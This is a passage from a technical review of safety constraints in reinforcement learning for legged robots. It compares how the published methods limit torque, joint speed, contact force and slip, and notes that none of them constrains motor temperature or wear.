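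*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) agrees that limits in physical units are easier to tune, but argues that estimating a separate cost for each constraint complicates the method and destabilizes training as the number of constraints grows. Kim and colleagues' shared network partly answers this objection, since it handled ten constraints with little extra computation. The lunar study prefers Constraints as Terminations (*CaT*), which randomly ends training episodes early when constraints are violated and works with ordinary PPO.

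## Hardware limits as early terminations, and which quantities the published constraint sets cover

The budget methods need a running estimate of future cost for every constraint. *CaT* (2024), by Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, avoids this by changing a few lines of ordinary PPO. When a simulated robot violates a limit, the training program scales down all reward from that moment on, as if the episode had ended with some probability. The simulation continues, so the policy can still learn to get back within the limit.

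### How a violation reduces future reward

For each constraint i, the program calculates the excess vᵢ, which is the amount by which a quantity exceeds its limit, or zero if it doesn't. The termination probability is

δ = the largest value, over all constraints, of pᵢ × min(vᵢ/mᵢ, 1).

Here mᵢ is a running maximum of the excess. After each batch of simulated experience, the program updates it with a number a between 0 and 1:

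new m = a × old m + (1 − a) × largest excess in the batch.

The remaining factor, pᵢ, is the highest termination probability that a constraint can produce. It is 1 for hard constraints, which cover collisions of the body or knees and foot forces above 50 N. For soft constraints it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the policy can explore before enforcement tightens. The soft constraints include limits of 3 N m on torque, 16 rad/s on joint speed and 800 rad/s² on joint acceleration, along with several on posture and gait.

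Suppose that late in training a robot exceeds three limits at the same moment. The measured values and running maxima below are invented.

| Quantity | Value | Limit | Excess v | Running maximum m | p | p × v/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 3.6 N m | 3 N m | 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| Joint speed | 17 rad/s | 16 rad/s | 1 | 8 | 0.25 | 0.031 |
| Foot force | 52 N | 50 N | 2 | 40 | 1 | 0.05 |

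The largest result is 0.125, so the robot keeps 87.5 per cent of its reward from then on. If it earns 1 point per step and γ is 0.99, its discounted future reward is about 100 points, and this single violation removes 12.5 of them. A policy that repeated the violation at every step would collect about 6.5 points in total.

As the policy improves, the running maximum m falls, so the same violation gets a higher termination probability. Once the worst torque excess in a batch has shrunk to 0.6 N m, m moves toward 0.6 and the probability for the same violation rises from 0.125 toward 0.25.

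Because only the largest result matters, the excess speed and foot force in the example don't reduce the robot's reward any further. The example also shows that a hard constraint is not always strict. By the formula, a collision, which either happens or doesn't, cancels all later reward, but a foot force of 52 N would cancel only 5 per cent of it. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, which reuses the method, nevertheless describes any hard violation as eliminating all later reward.

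### Torque violations on Solo-12

The researchers tested the method on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot with an open design, whose motors should not apply more than 3 N m. They measured how often any of the twelve joints exceeded that limit. This measure is stricter than the average over joints that Kim and colleagues used.

In simulation on flat ground, torque exceeded the limit 0.5 per cent of the time with *CaT* and 8 per cent with N-P3O, one of the budget methods. *CaT* also earned 15 per cent more reward for following speed commands. But the N-P3O figures come from the *CaT* researchers' own version of that algorithm, which had difficulty converging until they turned two gait constraints into rewards. Lee and colleagues had nearly eliminated violations using N-P3O with a single constraint, so the 8 per cent may partly reflect how hard N-P3O is to tune for many constraints.

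Two stricter versions of *CaT* learned nothing. One ended all future reward at any violation, and the other treated every constraint as hard. The researchers suggest that the first failed because an untrained robot always violates some constraint, so it never receives a useful signal. This is plausible with more than 60 individual constraints. If random movement violated each of 60 constraints 5 per cent of the time, independently of the others, fewer than 5 per cent of moments would be free of violations.

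To test the real robot, the researchers built a course with stairs, a slope and a 24 cm platform about as high as the robot's body. Cameras around the course tracked the robot so that the program could give it the shape of the ground. One version of *CaT* rewarded the policy for following the commanded speed, while another counted straying more than 0.2 m/s from the command as a violation. The averages cover 160 attempts per version.

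| Version | Success, whole course | Time above 3 N m | Success, stairs taken sideways | Success, platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as a reward | 79.4% | 0.5% | 42.5% | 77.5% |
| Speed as a constraint | 90.6% | 1.7% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Style constraints active on all terrain | 34.4% | 3.7% | 40.0% | 17.5% |

On rough ground, the normal versions switch off the style constraints, such as keeping the body level. Leaving them on made the robot worse at climbing and increased torque violations, so adding constraints does not necessarily protect the motors better.

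The 0.5 per cent figure makes the first version look slightly better than it was. With speed as a reward, the robot often refused to walk onto the stairs sideways, and a robot standing in front of an obstacle rarely exceeds a torque limit. The researchers think the second version explores riskier movements to meet its speed constraint. The formula may be another reason, because a stuck robot already loses reward for missing its speed, so a smaller torque violation that gets it moving does not reduce its reward further.

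These are good measurements of compliance with a torque limit on hardware. The 50 N limit was meant to stop the feet from hitting the ground too hard, but the researchers report no foot forces, so readers can't tell whether the real robot obeyed it. They also report no motor temperatures.

### Damaged batteries in SoloParkour

In *SoloParkour*, Chane-Sane, Amigo and colleagues (2024) trained the same robot to climb, leap and crawl using its own depth camera. They first trained a policy that received the exact shape of the terrain, then used its experience to help train one that works from camera images. They enforced the constraints with *CaT* in both stages, and took the square root of the amount by which each limit was exceeded to make training less sensitive to extreme values.

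The real robot climbed a 40 cm step, one and a half times its own height, in 85 per cent of trials. It cleared a 35 cm gap in 70 per cent and crawled under a bar 20 cm above the ground in every trial. In successful simulated runs, the policy exceeded the torque limit less than 4 per cent of the time on most levels. A policy trained without constraints in the second stage got further along the simulated courses but violated the limits far more often.

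Chane-Sane and colleagues write that the policy respected the motor limits but probably demanded more current than the batteries could supply. They had not anticipated this, so neither the simulator nor the constraints accounted for it. They believe the excess demand damaged the batteries during the experiments, which made the problem worse.

Limits on individual joints do not cap their combined power demand. With the limits from *CaT*, a joint at both 3 N m and 16 rad/s produces 48 W of mechanical power. Twelve such joints would draw 576 W, plus the motors' heat losses. The joints would never all reach both limits together, but many of them push hard at once during a leap.

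This is one of the most direct reports of a policy that harms the hardware while staying within its stated limits. But it is an inference by the people who ran the robot, since they publish no battery currents or torque records from the real trials.

### An average force on the Bolt biped

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Unstable Point-Feet Bipedal Locomotion* (Roux, Chane-Sane and colleagues, 2025) applies *CaT* to Bolt, a two-legged robot with Solo's motors and small, point-like feet. The safety constraints cover torque, joint speed, joint acceleration and foot force, but the paper does not list their values. The robot withstood pushes, recovered when someone pulled away the carpet under it, and made more than 50 jumps in a row.

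To judge long-term damage from impacts, Roux and colleagues estimated the ground reaction force from the robot's joint movements and torques. The mean force was 90 per cent of the robot's weight at every speed. They conclude that the real robot satisfies the force constraint and that the low force helps it last longer.

The mean can't support either conclusion because, in steady walking, it depends only on how many feet share the robot's weight, not on how hard they land. If both feet are down for 11 per cent of the time and one foot for the rest, an average of 1.11 feet carry the weight, so each carries an average of 1/1.11 = 90 per cent of it while in contact. Peak forces, particularly during the jumps, would test the constraint, but Roux and colleagues do not report them.

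### Foot slip and impact force in simulated lunar gravity

The lunar study, published in October 2026, adds a constraint on foot slip. Its robot is a simulated Unitree Go2 with an arm on its back. A foot violates the slip constraint if it moves sideways faster than a set speed while carrying more than a small load. The study also makes peak foot force a hard constraint, partly to prevent damage and partly because a forceful step in one-sixth of Earth's gravity could launch the robot off the ground.

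The researchers compared a policy trained under the full set of constraints with one trained under the hard constraints alone. The figures are shares of time spent violating constraints over 5,000 simulated ten-second runs.

| Quantity | All constraints | Hard constraints only |
|---|---|---|
| Knee torque | 0.006% | 13.92% |
| Joint speed | 0% | 4.89% |
| Foot slip | 2.52% | 4.27% |

Constraints nearly eliminated violations of the torque and speed limits but cut the time spent slipping by only 41 per cent. Only the largest violation counts at any moment, so a larger violation can mask slip. The robot exceeded its walking-speed limit 11.58 per cent of the time, but masking by that constraint does not explain the remaining slip, because the time spent slipping stayed at 2.53 per cent when the researchers removed the constraint.

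The full policy never exceeded the foot-force limit in these runs, but the test ground was softer than the rigid ground in training, which probably made the limit easier to meet.

The lunar study also identifies a problem with combining *CaT* and ordinary penalties. A violation scales down the whole reward, including the penalties. If a policy loses 0.4 points per step for using too much power, a violation with δ = 0.25 reduces that loss to 0.3, and one with δ = 1 removes it. A penalty on motor heat would therefore weaken just when the torque went over its limit. A violation still lowers the total reward when that total is positive, but if penalties outweigh the task reward, a violation can leave the policy better off.

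The lunar study addresses this problem by rewarding low power instead of penalizing high power, using the term exp(−power/μ), which is never negative. For the same reason, *SoloParkour* adds 0.5 to the reward at every step and replaces any negative total with zero.

The walking tasks in *LOCU* constrain balance, body height and footstep timing, which are not hardware limits. *LoComposition* (2026) uses constraints only for operating limits and relies on an energy term to shape the gait.

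### Training inside the motor's operating range

A simulator can also make some violations impossible. A spinning motor generates a voltage that opposes the battery, so the faster it turns, the less voltage remains to drive current through the windings. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, describe the available range with

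−V ≤ (R/Kt) × torque + speed/Kv ≤ V,

where V is the battery voltage, R is the winding resistance, and Kt and Kv are constants of the motor. If the battery supplies 80 V and the motor's rotation already opposes it with 60 V, the remaining 20 V can produce only a quarter of the torque that the full voltage would allow at standstill. A separate peak limit applies at low speeds. During training, the simulator cuts off any torque outside this range.

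The cut-off was meant to make the robot faster. On a treadmill, the 45 kg KAIST Hound ran at 6.5 m/s with a policy trained with the cut-off and at 4.5 m/s with one trained without it, which had learned to rely on torque that the real motors could not produce. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, use a more accurate version of the torque-speed range and report 13.2 m/s on a treadmill with a 36.5 kg robot, which they believe is a record. In their comparison of training methods, removing the range lowered the top speed from 12.4 to 11.0 m/s.

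This kind of training matches the simulator to the motor but does little to protect the motor from sustained use, because a policy can run at the edge of the range for the whole episode. Shin and colleagues describe their peak torque as a recommended maximum that keeps the windings from burning out. But they define it as the point where torque falls 20 per cent short of a straight-line relation with current, which is a sign of magnetic saturation. The definition doesn't include temperature or time.

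Their reward does penalize slip, squared torque and the vertical speed of a foot just before contact. Tao and colleagues penalize slip only in the fast stage of training, where they also reduce the penalty on joint acceleration by 60 per cent.

### Coverage of the published sets

The table compares the quantities these studies limit. "Limit" means a constraint in training, and "cut-off" means the simulator prevents larger values. The last two rows also show reward penalties, because those studies do not use constrained reinforcement learning. In the other rows, a dash means only that the quantity is not constrained.

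| Study | Torque | Joint speed | Joint acceleration | Contact force | Slip | Temperature | Wear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Limit | Limit | – | – | Limit | – | – |
| Lee and colleagues | Limit (real-robot test) | Limit | – | – | – | – | – |
| *CaT* | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | – | – | – |
| *SoloParkour* | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | – | – | – |
| Roux and colleagues (Bolt) | Limit | Limit | Limit | Limit | – | – | – |
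| Lunar study | Limit | Limit | – | Limit | Limit | – | – |
| Shin and colleagues | Cut-off, penalty | Cut-off, penalty | Penalty | – | Penalty | – | – |
| Tao and colleagues | Cut-off | Cut-off | Penalty | – | Penalty | – | – |

Every study covers torque and joint speed, which a designer can look up in a motor's specifications, but none covers temperature or wear. The lunar study comes closest, since it sets its torque limits partly to preserve the motors and keep their heat within what passive cooling can remove.

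### What a limit at each step misses

Whether a torque limit can do that job depends on how long the torque lasts. A Solo-12 joint that holds 2.9 N m never violates the 3 N m limit. Compared with a gait whose RMS torque is 1.5 N m, it produces

(2.9/1.5)² ≈ 3.7

times as much heat in the motor. This is a calculation from the physics of Joule heating, and nobody has measured it on Solo-12. If the gentler gait left the motor 20 °C warmer than the air, the steady hold would eventually leave it about 75 °C warmer, ignoring the rise in winding resistance.

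*CaT* could even favour the behaviour that generates more heat. Suppose the gentler gait spends 2 per cent of its time at 3.5 N m and has an RMS torque of 1.43 N m the rest of the time, so its overall RMS torque is 1.5 N m. It loses reward at each peak, whereas the joint that holds 2.9 N m loses none.

These four limits also allow vibration. *CaT* lets a joint's target angle change at up to 80 rad/s. At 50 commands a second, that is 1.6 rad per command, and with the robot's spring constant of 4 N m per radian, the torque can change by 6.4 N m. A joint could switch from full torque in one direction to full torque in the other at every command. If the leg's inertia about that joint is 0.01 kg m² (an invented value), the acceleration is about 300 rad/s² and the speed peaks at about 3 rad/s, both well within their limits. The *CaT* researchers don't report such shaking, and smoother movement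 may earn more reward.

### Which missing quantities designers could add now

The training program can constrain battery current without a new sensor or an elaborate model. The simulator already computes every joint's torque and speed, so the program can add up mechanical power and Joule heating, divide by the battery voltage, and treat any current above the battery's rating as a violation. Chane-Sane and colleagues name this constraint as a next step.

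Slip is just as easy to measure in simulation, and Kim and colleagues and the lunar study already limit it. Checking the limit on a real robot is harder because joint sensors don't directly measure whether a foot is sliding. The cameras around the Solo-12 course tracked the robot's body, but checking for slip would require tracking its feet as well.

Limiting temperature requires a thermal model, such as those fitted for Olaf's neck and the Go2. With *CaT*, a limit on the steady-state temperature that Ségas and colleagues calculate would work better than one on the current temperature, which barely changes during a ten-second episode. *CaT* acts only on the largest violation, so twelve such limits, one per motor, with a shared running maximum would act on the hottest motor without another formula.

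Without a full thermal model, a designer could still cap each motor's average Joule heat, which Roux and colleagues already calculate for Bolt to estimate the robot's energy use.

Contact force is difficult to constrain because its simulated value can spike. Each training batch in *CaT* contains about 98,000 samples, and the running maximum follows the largest violation among them. If spikes regularly exceed the limit by 500 N, a real excess of 10 N produces a termination probability of 10/500 = 0.02. The square root in *SoloParkour* raises this to 0.14. Limiting the foot's downward speed just before contact would avoid the spikes, and Shin and colleagues already penalize that speed.

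Wear is the only quantity in the table that designers could not yet limit with any confidence. Wu and colleagues could calculate fatigue in a handheld tool because they knew its shape and material. Calculating it for a gearbox would require the loads on its teeth during impacts and the two constants that relate load to the number of cycles a part survives. The *BiPathCPG* bench test produced failures at only one load, which is not enough to determine both constants. A program could still limit a substitute, such as the average fifth power of torque, but any threshold would be a guess until someone runs gearboxes to failure at several loads.
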